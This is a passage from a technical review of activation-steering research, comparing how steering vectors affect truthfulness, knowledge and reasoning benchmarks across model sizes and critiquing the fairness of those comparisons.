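| Llama 2 7B Chat | 28.5% | 32.8% | 37.0% | 8.5 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 35.4% | 35.0% | 38.7% | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B base | 39.5% | 30.7% | 45.6% | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 40.2% | 24.5% | 44.4% | 4.2 |

With REAL, the base model gained more than its tuned version in both pairs. For Qwen the difference is only 2 points, and each steered score has a reported uncertainty of just over 1 point, so the Llama pair is the better evidence.

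The tuned models gained less on MC1 from steering than the base models did, even though they started only 1 to 2 points higher. The usual explanation, that instruction tuning had already provided part of the gain, doesn't fit these results very well, because the tuned models should then have started well ahead.

The base and chat versions gain almost equally when the vectors are trained instead of computed. Zhan and colleagues combined their choice of heads with LoFiT, an existing method that trains the vectors to make the model prefer true answers. This raised Llama 2 7B base by 32.7 points to 59.6% and the chat version by 32.4 points to 60.9%. The two versions apparently had about the same room for improvement, and the computed vectors achieved more of it in the base model. The researchers trained on one part of TruthfulQA and tested on another, so some of the gain may come from fitting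 the vectors to the sort of answer the benchmark counts as true.

Zhan and colleagues found that REAL's gain on the 13B chat model was less than half its gain on the 7B one, and that inference-time intervention stopped helping at 13B. Zou and colleagues had found equal or larger gains at 13B on the same two models and the same metric. Zhan and colleagues steered the same number of heads in both models, which is a smaller share of the total in the 13B model and may explain some of the drop. The disagreement also shows that a size trend found with one method is weak evidence about the trend with another.

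#### Failures in newer models

Inference-time intervention lowered the MC1 scores of both Qwen2.5 models, and it lowered that of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 38.6% to 36.7%. Zhan and colleagues suspect that the cause is grouped-query attention, which these newer models use. In this design, several heads share part of their computation, so probes that examine one head at a time may pick the wrong heads. REAL steers the same models with the same kind of vector and gains 4 to 6 points, so the vectors can still work in them.

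These failures also inflate the REAL study's headline result, a relative improvement of up to 81.5%. That figure compares REAL with inference-time intervention on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, where the intervention had lowered the score to 24.5%. Compared with no steering, REAL raised the model's score by 4.2 points.

Zhan and colleagues had OpenAI's gpt-5-mini judge written answers too. It rated 33.3% of the answers from unsteered Llama 2 7B Chat as true but only 5.3% as informative, for a combined score of 1.75%. REAL raised that score to 21.4%, and it raised the score of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct from 17.2% to 32.1%. Wang and colleagues had recorded a combined score of 48.6% for unsteered Llama 2 7B Chat. Different prompts may explain some of the gap, but it is clearly too large for the two studies' scores to be combined into one trend.

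### The effect on MMLU

A vector that makes a model more truthful could also damage its knowledge, and several studies checked this with MMLU. Scores rose in the early results. Li and colleagues raised the MMLU score of Llama 1 7B from 35.7% to 40.2% with their TruthfulQA vectors. ACT raised the same model's score from 35.0% to 36.9%, and its score on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, from 50.6% to 52.5%. However, guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so a model that scores 35% has little knowledge to lose.

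The losses were much larger in newer models. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, tested activation addition as a baseline for their own method. The baseline raised the truth score on TruthfulQA by 17.3 points in Gemma 2 2B and by 17.8 in Llama 3 8B, but lowered MMLU by 16.6 and 18.1 points. The gains and losses were nearly the same at the two sizes, although the models come from different families.

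At 70B, the drop in knowledge scores depends on the steering method. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares several ways of steering Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty. StMP stayed within about 3 MMLU points of the unsteered model, while StTP lost 16 points at the strength chosen for it. StTP steers an activation when it falls on the dishonest side of a boundary. In this model, activations for neutral text fall on that side too, so StTP also steered harmless questions that needed no correction. Steering towards compassion with StTP left the model's abilities largely intact.

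Hao and colleagues saw a larger MMLU loss in Llama 3 70B than in the 8B model, but they used one simple method at a fixed strength. The honesty results suggest that a 70B model can keep nearly all its knowledge if the method selects when to steer. There is no matching test of the same methods on a small model, so it is unclear whether large models need this selectivity more.

### Methods tested on many models

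Most of the studies above used a few models, often from one family. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three published methods on many more models.

#### DoLa

One of these methods, DoLa, adds no vector, so it isn't activation steering in the sense used here. It compares the next-word probabilities at the last layer with those that an earlier layer would give, and favours words whose probability has risen between the two. The idea is that factual knowledge enters in the later layers. DoLa is still relevant because it became popular after raising truthfulness in Llama 1, and because Da Silva and colleagues tested it at up to 72B. They used TruthfulQA and FACTOR, a test in which the model has to prefer the accurate continuation of a news text:

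| Model | MC1 without DoLa | MC1 with DoLa | FACTOR without DoLa | FACTOR with DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26% | 32% | 58% | 63% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23% | 26% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama 2 7B | 29% | 29% | 72% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32% | 32% | 76% | 76% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39% | 37% | 69% | 68% |
| Llama 2 70B | 37% | 34% | 83% | 82% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | 35% | 85% | 86% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44% | 39% | 82% | 82% |

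DoLa helped Llama 1 7B on both tests and did not help any of the three large models on TruthfulQA. That looks like a method that fails at scale until one reads the rows for Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, which did not improve on TruthfulQA either. Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B also stayed the same on both tests. What sets Llama 1 7B apart is therefore not its size. (Some of the small differences are unreliable. In a more detailed table, the researchers give Qwen 2 7B a starting score of 35.5%, which would turn its loss into a gain.)

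The researchers tracked the probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers across the network's layers. In the models where DoLa failed, both probabilities stayed low through most layers and then rose together at the same late layer, so earlier layers provided no useful information about which answer was right. In OLMo, this pattern was already present after 100 billion tokens, early in training.

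Part of DoLa's originally reported improvement came from a scoring error. The original study added up raw scores for the words in each answer without converting them to probabilities, which favoured longer answers. Da Silva and colleagues reproduced the effect without DoLa by adding 20 to every raw score in unmodified Llama 1 7B. This raised MC1 from 25.7% to 31.8%, the same score DoLa gets with correct scoring. On MC2, a measure that allows several true answers, correct scoring reduced DoLa's result for this model from 64% to 52%, still above the 41% without DoLa.

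#### Function vectors and task vectors

The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, aim to replace the examples in a few-shot prompt. Researchers make a function vector by showing the model ten worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, and averaging the output of the attention heads that matter most for the task. Adding this vector to the residual stream should make the model do the task without examples. A task vector comes from the activations at one layer after five examples. It replaces the model's activations at that layer instead of being added to them, so of the two, only function vectors are activation steering in the strict sense.

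Da Silva and colleagues tested 36 models from 1.5B to 70B on antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translation. They compared each model's steered accuracy with its accuracy when the prompt contained five examples. Function vectors with the original settings reached at least 90% of the five-example accuracy in 20% of model-task combinations, and in 52% after a search over layers, strengths and numbers of heads. Task vectors reached that level in 35% after a search over layers only.

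The researchers found almost no pattern across models for function vectors. The 27B version of Gemma 2 did especially badly, while both generations of OLMo did reasonably well. Task vectors were more stable in larger models and worked fairly well in all seven models of 13B or more. This gives some support to the view that larger models can be steered at least as well as smaller ones, but task vectors overwrite activations instead of adding to them. Because overwriting removes the original signal at that point, this test would not show whether large models are harder to steer with added vectors.

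Post-training also affected the two methods differently. Function vectors worked better on average in post-trained models than in base models, especially where the base model had done poorly, and the advantage was larger when the vector combined many heads. Task vectors worked worse after post-training. Da Silva and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may spread a model's access to information over more of the network. A vector built from many heads could still capture it, while one built from the few heads in the original setting would miss more of it.

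## What reasoning training changes

If a base model already has most of the ability that its reasoning-trained version shows, steering the base model should reproduce much of the improvement. Venhoff and colleagues tested this and found that steering recovered about three quarters of the improvement when the reasoning model was trained with reinforcement learning, but only about a tenth when it was trained to imitate a stronger model.

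### Sorting reasoning into steps

Long reasoning contains recurring kinds of step, such as restating the question, doing a calculation or checking a result. Venhoff and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find these kinds instead of listing them by hand. They collected reasoning on 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of MMLU, split it into about 430,000 sentences, and averaged the reasoning-trained model's activations over each sentence. The autoencoder then had to rebuild each average from a few learned directions:

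z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_enc))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the average for one sentence and x̂ is the rebuilt version. The list z has one score per direction, and TopK sets all but the three highest to zero. The W and b terms are learned in training. Autoencoders of this kind usually have more directions than the activations have entries. This one had between 5 and 50 directions, so each had to cover a broad category of sentences.

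Another language model read example sentences and named each direction, for example "Problem Decomposition" or "Numeric Computation". Language models also graded how clear and distinct the categories were, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not check these grades against human judgement. This matters little for the benchmark scores, because steering doesn't use the names.

### Training one vector per category

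The July 2026 version of the study trains the vectors on 9,794 questions, about half of them from MATH. The reasoning-trained model answers each question first. The base model then reads the answer, and the researchers mark the tokens where its own most probable choice differs from what the reasoning-trained model wrote. The autoencoder assigns each marked token to a category. Gradient descent adjusts the vector for that category so that the base model becomes more likely to write the reasoning-trained model's token. A small network, trained at the same time, sets the steering strength:

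h′ = h + α(h, c) · v_c

Here v_c is the vector for category c, and the strength α depends on both the category and the base model's current activations.

At test time, the reasoning-trained model processes the base model's output as it is generated, and its activations determine when to steer and which category to use. In one example, Qwen2.5-32B was asked for the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| if ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. Without steering, it answered incorrectly. With about 12% of its tokens steered, it first arrived at 1, wrote that this looked too low, tried a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, and gave the correct answer, 17.

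### Results for nine pairs

The study covers nine pairs of models. Four of the reasoning-trained models come from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a project that applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5 base models. Four are distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The last is QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training. This is how the steering worked on MATH500, a standard set of 500 MATH problems:

| Base model | Reasoning training | Tokens steered | Average strength | Most frequent category |
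|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | RL | 5.9% | 0.74 | Algebraic manipulation steps |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | RL | 4.9% | 1.19 | Substitution and computation |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL | 5.9% | 1.55 | Stepwise analysis |
| Qwen2.5-32B | RL | 12.2% | 9.95 | Performing calculations |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Distilled | 12.0% | 3.96 | Metacognitive self-prompts |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Distilled | 12.5% | 0.26 | Restating the question |
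| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 12.9% | 2.23 | Problem restatement |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 23.4% | 5.02 | Evaluating expressions |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Both (QwQ-32B) | 22.7% | 6.71 | Arithmetic computation steps |

On average, steering recovered about 76% of the gap in the RL-trained pairs and 11% in the distilled ones. For QwQ-32B it recovered between 14% and 29%.

The difference between RL-trained and distilled pairs makes sense. An RL-trained model learned from its own attempts, so it stays fairly close to what the base model might have written. R1, which the distilled models imitate, is far larger and may use steps that the base model can't carry out. Cai and colleagues, using a simpler method, saw the same difference between teachers.

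Some of the failure in distilled pairs may be due to style. In the 14B pair, 82% of the steered tokens on MATH500 restated the problem, which probably does little to help the model solve it. The training answers also stopped at 2,048 tokens, whereas R1's distilled models often need more than 3,000 for a MATH problem, so the vectors may have been trained mostly on the openings of long answers.

#### How the result changes with size

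The four RL-trained pairs are unusually well suited to comparing model sizes because they share a model family and a training project. On MATH500, the share of the gap recovered fell from 95% at 0.5B to 60% at 32B, while the gain rose from 9 to 21 points.

Steering could add more points to the larger model while recovering a smaller share of the gain from reinforcement learning because that gain was much larger. Dividing the points steering added by the share it recovered gives a gain from reinforcement learning of about 9 or 10 points at 0.5B and 35 points at 32B. Steering fell short of that gain by less than a point at the smallest size and by about 14 points at the largest.

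The falling share is therefore weak evidence that larger models are harder to steer. The vectors improved the 32B model by more than twice as many points as the 0.5B model. But the part that steering couldn't recover also grew, either because a few fixed vectors can't make all the corrections that a large model learns, or because reinforcement learning gave the large model some ability that its base version lacked.

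The average strength also rose with size, from 0.74 to 9.95. We can't tell whether the larger model needed stronger steering, because training could also change the lengths of the vectors.

Among the distilled pairs, the share recovered grows with size, the opposite of the trend in the RL-trained pairs. The comparison across distilled pairs is much less clean because their base models differ in more than size. The 1.5B base model had extra training on mathematics, the 8B one is a Llama model, and only the 14B and 32B ones are ordinary Qwen2.5 models. The share recovered in the Llama pair could be low because of its model family, which would make the trend look steeper than it is.

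#### The prompt and the choice of vectors

Venhoff and colleagues gave the base models a bare question-and-answer prompt, so that any reasoning would come from the vectors rather than the prompt. They gave the reasoning-trained models an added instruction to reason step by step and put the answer in a box. The measured gap between the base and reasoning-trained models therefore includes whatever the base models would have gained from the same instruction. That gain could be large, since Sinii and colleagues gained a lot by adding the single word "To", and it could differ between model sizes.

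The researchers also warn that results vary between training runs. For each pair, they trained three sets of vectors and kept the one that did best on 788 questions that were not in the benchmarks. The selection therefore didn't directly inflate the benchmark scores, but a single run would usually do somewhat worse.

### The earlier version of the study

The October 2025 version reported much higher recovery for QwQ-32B and had no purely RL-trained pairs. These were its results on MATH500:

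| Base model | Reasoning-trained model | Unsteered | Steered | Reasoning-trained score | Points gained | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1 distilled | 66.2% | 68.4% | 78.6% | 2.2 | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | R1 distilled | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 1.8 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1 distilled | 59.1% | 74.6% | 85.7% | 15.5 | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1 distilled | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 15.2 | 57% |
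| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 21.0 | 91% |

The 91% in the last row was the study's headline result, but the newer version does not repeat it. The table also gives two unsteered scores for the same base model, 59.4% and 63.4%, so differences of a few points between rows may mean little.

The two versions differ in several ways that could explain the drop. In the October version, the researchers tried several steering strengths at each steered token and kept the resulting token to which the reasoning-trained model gave the highest probability, so that model helped choose the words as well as the kind of step. The July version instead uses the small network for this, and that network receives only the base model's activations. In October, the smaller base models had 50 combinations of strength and token range to choose from. When the researchers allowed only six, the gain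 of Qwen2.5-14B on MATH500 fell from 15.5 to 10.3 points, and Llama 3.1 8B went from a gain of 1.8 points to a loss of 5.4. Some of this may be because the smaller set left out low strengths, which worked well for the Llama model.

The October version also added a general vector, trained on random samples of the reasoning-trained model's text, alongside the category vectors. The July formula has no general vector. The prompt changed too. The October one had asked the base model to explain its reasoning step by step. Because so many things changed at once, it's impossible to tell how much each contributed.

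#### What random vectors achieved

The October version includes controls for the QwQ-32B pair on MATH500, and they weaken the headline result further:

| Steering applied to Qwen2.5-32B | Score | Points gained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | – |
| General vector only | 76.8% | 13.4 |
| General vector and random vectors | 77.2% | 13.8 |
| General vector and category vectors, category chosen at random | 77.8% | 14.4 |
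| Full method | 84.4% | 21.0 |

The general vector alone produced almost two thirds of the gain. Adding random vectors to it improved results by almost nothing, so disturbing the activations doesn't help by itself. The category vectors also added only about a point when the researchers picked the category at random.

The full method scored about 7 points higher than these controls, or around 35 problems out of 500. This is decent evidence that both the directions and their timing matter, but the effect is much smaller than one might infer from the 21 points. Most of the gain came from a vector that had nothing to do with choosing the right step. Much of the improvement may come from making the base model write in the general manner of a reasoning-trained model.

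### The reasoning-trained model has to run alongside

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that base models can already carry out reasoning steps and that reasoning training mainly teaches them when to do so. In their method, the base model carries out the steps, while the reasoning-trained model determines when to use them.

The method can't work without the reasoning-trained model whose score it is meant to match. Anyone who has that model could simply use it and avoid running two models. The share of the gap recovered is evidence about where the ability comes from, but it isn't a measure of how much a researcher could get out of a base model that has no reasoning-trained version yet.

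It is also unclear how much the timing of the steering helps. The researchers argue that 15 vectors contain too little information to produce the right words for hundreds of problems. The vectors alone do, but the reasoning-trained model also makes a new series of choices for each problem. With ten categories, each choice carries up to 3.3 bits of information. A 500-token answer steered at 12% of its tokens would include 60 choices, or up to about 200 bits, not counting the information carried by the choice of which tokens to steer.

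I doubt that these choices pass the final answer to the base model, since nothing in the training teaches it to read them as a code. But they do convey a judgement about what to do next. Knowing when to check a result or break a problem into parts may be a large part of the ability to solve hard problems, and the base model lacks that knowledge.

This objection doesn't apply to steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning, because they need no second model at test time. But this method adds the same vector at every token, so it gives less evidence about which steps the base model can perform.

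### A direction that only works after training

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied one reasoning behaviour, backtracking, in which a model drops its current approach and tries another. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with the version distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Venhoff and Neel Nanda worked on both studies.

The distilled model wrote answers to 300 questions, and GPT-4o marked the sentences in which the model backtracked. The researchers then ran the same text through both models and computed a steering vector for each by subtracting its average layer 10 activation over all the text from its average just before backtracking. The best place to record the activations was 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually near the start of the previous sentence. A vector taken from there is more likely to capture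 what leads to backtracking than one taken from the word "Wait" itself.

The base model's vector made the distilled model backtrack about as much as the distilled model's own vector did. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Neither vector made the base model backtrack at any strength the researchers tried.

Ward and colleagues conclude that training took a direction the base model was already using for something else and connected it to a new behaviour. They checked whether the backtracking vector simply raises the probability of words like "wait". It doesn't do so directly, so it must work through later layers. Vectors for other kinds of sentence, such as deductions, had much less effect. Random noise also made the distilled model write "Wait" more often, though less than the backtracking vector did, so the behaviour is partly just easy to trigger.

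The direction doesn't fully explain backtracking, because it was also active in a lot of ordinary text and the model sometimes backtracked when it was absent. Ward and colleagues suspect it is one of several signals that work together.

#### How this fits with the steered base models

The two studies appear to disagree. Adding the backtracking vector to the base Llama model at the right moment did not make it backtrack, although it should have if training only taught the model when to use its abilities. This suggests that training also built part of the mechanism.

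But Venhoff and colleagues had little success with the Llama model. In the October version of their paper, steering recovered only 3% of its gap on MATH500, and distilled pairs also did badly in the July version. Both studies are therefore consistent with distillation adding abilities that steering can't produce in the base model. The strong evidence that base models already have the ability comes from the RL-trained Qwen pairs, which Ward and colleagues did not test.

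Another difference is that Ward and colleagues computed their vectors by averaging, while Venhoff and colleagues trained theirs to make the base model write what the reasoning-trained model wrote. A trained vector might produce backtracking in the base model even if an averaged one does not.

Finally, Ward and colleagues measured backtracking by how often the model wrote "wait" or "hmm". They read the sentences this method flagged and found that about 83% were real backtracking. But the method can miss a base model that changes course using different words. The steered Qwen model in the example above rejected its first answer without writing either word, and Llama 3.3 70B sometimes started over mid-answer despite having no R1-style training. With a broader measure, the base model's failure might look less complete.

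### Steering reasoning-trained models themselves

Besides testing whether steering can turn a base model into something like a reasoning model, researchers have steered models that already have reasoning training. They usually aim to change how long or how cautiously the model reasons.

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) studies steering in three distilled versions of R1: Qwen 1.5B, Llama 8B and Qwen 14B. The distilled models it examined wrote almost twice as many sentences per answer as ordinary models (27.6 against 14.4), with more backtracking, more expressions of uncertainty and more testing of examples. The researchers computed a vector for each of these behaviours and scaled it to the average length of the model's activations at the chosen layer. This scaling avoids much of the problem with units that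 affects other comparisons of model size.

In all three models, adding a behaviour's vector made that behaviour more common on 50 new tasks, and subtracting it made the behaviour less common. Reasoning training evidently doesn't stop computed vectors from working, at least up to 14B parameters. The study measured the share of text that showed each behaviour but did not report whether the answers were right, so its results don't show whether more backtracking improves accuracy.

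#### Fewer second thoughts

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, did measure accuracy. They noticed that models usually took more steps to check their work and switch approach on problems they got wrong than on problems of similar difficulty they got right. They split the model's reasoning on 1,000 MATH training problems at each blank line and sorted the pieces by keywords. Pieces with words like "wait" counted as reflection, those with words like "alternatively" as transition, and the rest as execution. The steering vector is the average activation for execution minus the average for the other two. They added it at a strength of 1 at the end of each piece of reasoning.

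They tested two distilled R1 models and a 32B model from the QwQ family. The main results come from greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token. An appendix gives results for random sampling at the settings that R1's developers recommend. On MATH500 the two sets look very different:

| Model | Greedy, unsteered → steered | Points gained | Sampled, unsteered → steered | Points gained | Tokens saved, greedy | Tokens saved, sampled |
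|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 distilled 1.5B | 67.0% → 78.0% | 11.0 | 79.9% → 81.6% | 1.7 | 30% | 26% |
| R1 distilled 7B | 85.8% → 89.4% | 3.6 | 89.7% → 91.3% | 1.6 | 21% | 19% |
| QwQ 32B | 90.4% → 91.0% | 0.6 | 91.1% → 92.5% | 1.4 | 19% | 13% |

(The 32B model is the preview release of QwQ in the greedy test and the full release in the sampled one.)

The gain appears to vanish as models grow with greedy decoding, but it is nearly the same at every size with sampling. The share of errors removed with sampling rises from 8% at 1.5B to 16% at both 7B and 32B. Taken alone, each half of the table could support one of the first two views of model size.

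Steering's large gain at 1.5B under greedy decoding probably comes mostly from breaking repetitive loops rather than from better mathematics. Chen and colleagues note that steering stops a model from getting trapped in endless rechecking. Greedy decoding makes such loops more likely because it has no random variation to interrupt them, and small models seem especially prone to them. Sampling breaks many of the loops without steering, and switching to it raised the unsteered model's score by 13 points, more than steering added.

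Greedy decoding had the opposite effect on the instruction-tuned Llama model that Sinii and colleagues studied, raising its unsteered score. A fair baseline for steering therefore depends on the model's training. For a reasoning-trained model, the baseline should be sampling at the recommended settings.

Measured that way, the gain on MATH500 is 1.4 to 1.7 points, or about eight problems, averaged over three runs. The reduction in tokens is much larger and more reliable, so the main benefit for mathematics is shorter reasoning.

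#### Larger gains on programming problems

The same vector, computed from mathematics problems, helped more on LiveCodeBench, a set of 400 Python programming problems. With sampling, the score rose by 2.6 points at 1.5B, from 49.7% to 56.3% at 7B, and from 76.2% to 82.8% at 32B. The share of errors removed grew with model size, from 4% to 13% to 28%. This is the study's best evidence that steering can make a reasoning-trained model more accurate.

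It's less clear that steering is needed. Chen and colleagues also tried directly lowering the probability of words like "wait" and "alternatively". This raised the programming score by 5.3 points at 32B, most of the 6.6 that steering gained, but lowered it at 1.5B. A larger model may benefit from reconsidering less often, whichever method is used. And if some of the unsteered answers hit a length limit before reaching a solution, shorter reasoning would raise the score by letting more of them finish.

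Removing the wrong kind of step lowers accuracy. When the researchers steered the 7B model to weaken execution instead of reflection, its MATH500 score fell from 85.8% to 65.0%. Reducing reflection as far as possible wasn't always best either, so some checking helps.

#### Steering for shorter reasoning in 2026

Newer work has mostly kept the goal of shorter reasoning but changed the form of the intervention. Li, Bergner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* that a fixed vector moves every activation by the same amount. The steered activations then have the same average as those for concise reasoning, but their spread can still differ.

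Their method, FlowSteer, trains a small network to give a direction of movement at each point, and follows it from the original activation x at t = 0 to the steered one at t = 1:

dx/dt = v(x, t)

Activations that start in different places can therefore move in different directions. This goes beyond just adding a steering vector, though the model's weights stay fixed.

Li and colleagues tested models of 1.5B, 7B and 32B parameters on five benchmarks and found that, at all three sizes, FlowSteer used fewer tokens than other methods for comparable accuracy. In the best case, it scored 6.0 points higher than the next-best method with 14.5% fewer tokens. This compares two interventions, so it doesn't show how much either improved on the unsteered model.

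Some of the newer methods also aim to improve accuracy. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) builds its vectors from signs of progress to make a correct solution more likely. It also describes ReBalance, a method that adjusts the steering strength as the model reasons, to keep it from dwelling on easy points or giving up on promising ones too early. Both methods are based on the idea that the right amount of reasoning depends on the problem, which steering towards brevity at a fixed strength doesn't account for.

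#### DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B

The largest reasoning-trained models in this line of work are DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights, and Qwen3-235B. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking*, tried to improve both. (They are not the team behind the adaptive steering of TruthfulQA answers.)

Each layer of these models contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. R1 picks 8 out of 256 and takes a weighted sum of their outputs. The researchers looked for experts that were active mainly at the marker that opens the model's reasoning, then multiplied the weights of the top two by 64 whenever the model picked them. Like activation steering, this changes the activations, but it amplifies something the model has computed instead of adding a fixed vector.

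The study's main results use one greedy answer per problem. An appendix averages over 16 sampled answers:

| Model | Test | Greedy, unsteered → steered | Sampled, unsteered → steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2024 | 73.3% → 83.3% | 74.8% → 76.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2025 | 63.3% → 73.3% | 68.5% → 67.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | AIME 2024 | 86.7% → 86.7% | 84.0% → 85.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | AIME 2025 | 66.7% → 73.3% | 82.7% → 82.1% |

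Each AIME test has 30 problems, so a gain of 10 points is three more correct answers. The researchers also chose the number of experts and the multiplier based on results on AIME 2024, which makes the first row unreliable. AIME 2025 is a fairer test, but the gain there disappears when answers are sampled.

Wang and colleagues suggest that random sampling dilutes the effect of their method. A simpler explanation is that the greedy gains were mostly luck, since one answer to each of 30 problems is a very noisy measure. The greedy baseline was also far below what the model could do, as unsteered Qwen3-235B scored 16 points higher on AIME 2025 with sampling than with greedy decoding.

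A prompt also produced much of the gain seen with greedy decoding. Telling R1 to finish each idea before moving on, along with some advice on presentation, raised its average over the two tests from 68.3% to 75.0%, compared with 78.3% for the amplified experts. With sampling, which gives more reliable results, the method did not shorten R1's reasoning. R1 wrote 2% more tokens on AIME 2024 and 4% more on AIME 2025, while Qwen3-235B wrote 1% to 2% fewer.

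## Whether comparisons between models are fair

Some of the gains in reasoning-trained models disappeared when researchers changed how the models picked their next word. A trend with model size can also disappear when researchers change how they steer the models. Two researchers who steer the same pair of models at different strengths or layers could disagree about which model is easier to steer.

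### Equal strengths are unequal pushes

The push from a given steering strength α depends on how long the steering vector and the activations are, and both differ between models and between layers. Raj's relative strength takes this into account:

η = |α| · ‖v‖ / ‖h‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length of the steering vector and ‖h‖ is the average length of the residual stream at the steered layer.

*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) reports activations about 244 to 391 long and emotion vectors 33 to 59 long at three layers of a model that reads both images and text. Suppose a vector is 45 long and the activations are 300 long. At α = 2, the researcher adds a vector of length 90, so η is 0.3. In a second model with the same vector length but activations 90 long, the same α gives an η of 1, meaning the added vector is as long as the activation. Testing both models at α = 2 would compare moderate steering in the first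 with steering that may well produce gibberish in the second.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets η directly, raising it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 in each of three models. But Wu and colleagues acknowledge that equal relative strengths don't guarantee equal effects. *FearCaut-Qwen* rejects this scale because an η of 1 would have meant a push about seven times larger than any contrast in its data.

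A sweep with a coherence limit avoids most of the problem. The researcher raises α in steps, discards every setting at which the text falls below a chosen standard of coherence, and records the largest effect among the rest. As in the Llama 3 sweeps, this peak effect doesn't depend on the units of α. The width of the usable range can also be compared across models as a ratio, so a range from 2 to 6 is as wide as one from 20 to 60. The steps must be fine enough to catch the peak, and the standard should be relative to each model's unsteered text, because a small base model may ramble even without steering.

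The same steering strength can be too weak for one model and too strong for another. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) steered three models of 1.7B to 3B towards 150 concepts and used another model to label 1.4 million outputs as under-steered, successful or over-steered. In every model, the success rate rose with strength and then fell. With vectors taken from trained classifiers, Llama 3.2 3B needed less than a twentieth of the strength that Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 2 2B needed. Any single strength would have made at least one of these models look nearly impossible to steer.

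### Layers and search effort

The choice of layer can reverse a size trend. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) steered two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models along sparse-autoencoder directions related to refusal. For each direction, they looked for the lowest strength, up to 20, that raised the refusal rate on 100 prompts by 10 points.

| Model | Layer | Relative depth | Directions that never reached the target | Average strength needed by the rest |
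|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 20 | 77% | 12% | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22 | 85% | 27% | 3.84 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 | 48% | 3% | 4.25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36 | 86% | 46% | 4.83 |

The 9B model looks easier or harder to steer than the 2B model depending on which layers are compared. At layer 20, fewer directions failed in the 9B model, so it looks easier to steer, but that layer is near the middle of the 9B model and three quarters of the way through the 2B model. At about 85% of the depth of each, the 9B model looks much harder to steer. Neither comparison is conclusive, because the steering strengths were not normalized and the keyword test for refusals caught only 57.5% of them.

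Steering models at the same relative depth doesn't ensure a fair comparison either. Raj found that the best layers to steer were 35% to 52% of the way through Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, but 63% to 70% of the way through Qwen2.5 7B. Steering every model near its middle would have put Qwen at a disadvantage.

Using the same steering setting for every model can make steering seem much less effective as models grow. Wu and colleagues steered five Qwen3 models, from 0.6B to 14B, two thirds of the way through the network with η set to 1. In order of model size, 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25% of concepts passed their tests. With settings they chose on separate concepts, the rates were 71%, 100%, 79%, 79% and 75%.

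The search also has to be equally thorough for each model. With nine strengths per layer, Llama 3 8B (32 layers) has 288 possible settings and Llama 3 70B (80 layers) has 720. Trying the same number of settings on both models covers a smaller share of the larger model's settings. But trying every layer gives the larger model more chances of a lucky result. If steering did nothing and each measured gain had a standard error of 2 points, the best of 32 independent results would average about 4 points and the best of 80 about 5. The real bias is smaller because neighbouring layers give similar results. Choosing the setting on one set of questions and measuring the gain on another avoids this bias.

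A vector added at one layer is also a smaller part of a deeper network. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) writes the steered residual stream at the last layer L as:

h_L = h_ℓ + αv + R(α)

Here h_ℓ is the unsteered stream at the steered layer ℓ, and R(α) is the sum of what the later layers add. The steering vector reaches the end intact, and the later layers can only oppose or reinforce it by adding to the stream. The size of their total contribution has an upper limit that does not depend on α. They could therefore completely cancel a weak steering vector but not an arbitrarily strong one, although the text may become incoherent before the vector is strong enough to outweigh them. A deeper network has more terms in R(α), so its limit may be higher.

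Steering at several layers is one way to counter this. *CircuitSteer* (2026) adds a vector at successive layers so that the stream can't drift back towards its unsteered path between them. A fair comparison of model sizes should test both single-layer and multi-layer steering. It also has to control the total steering strength, because the same strength at every layer adds up to more in an 80-layer model than in a 32-layer one.

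### The quality of the vector

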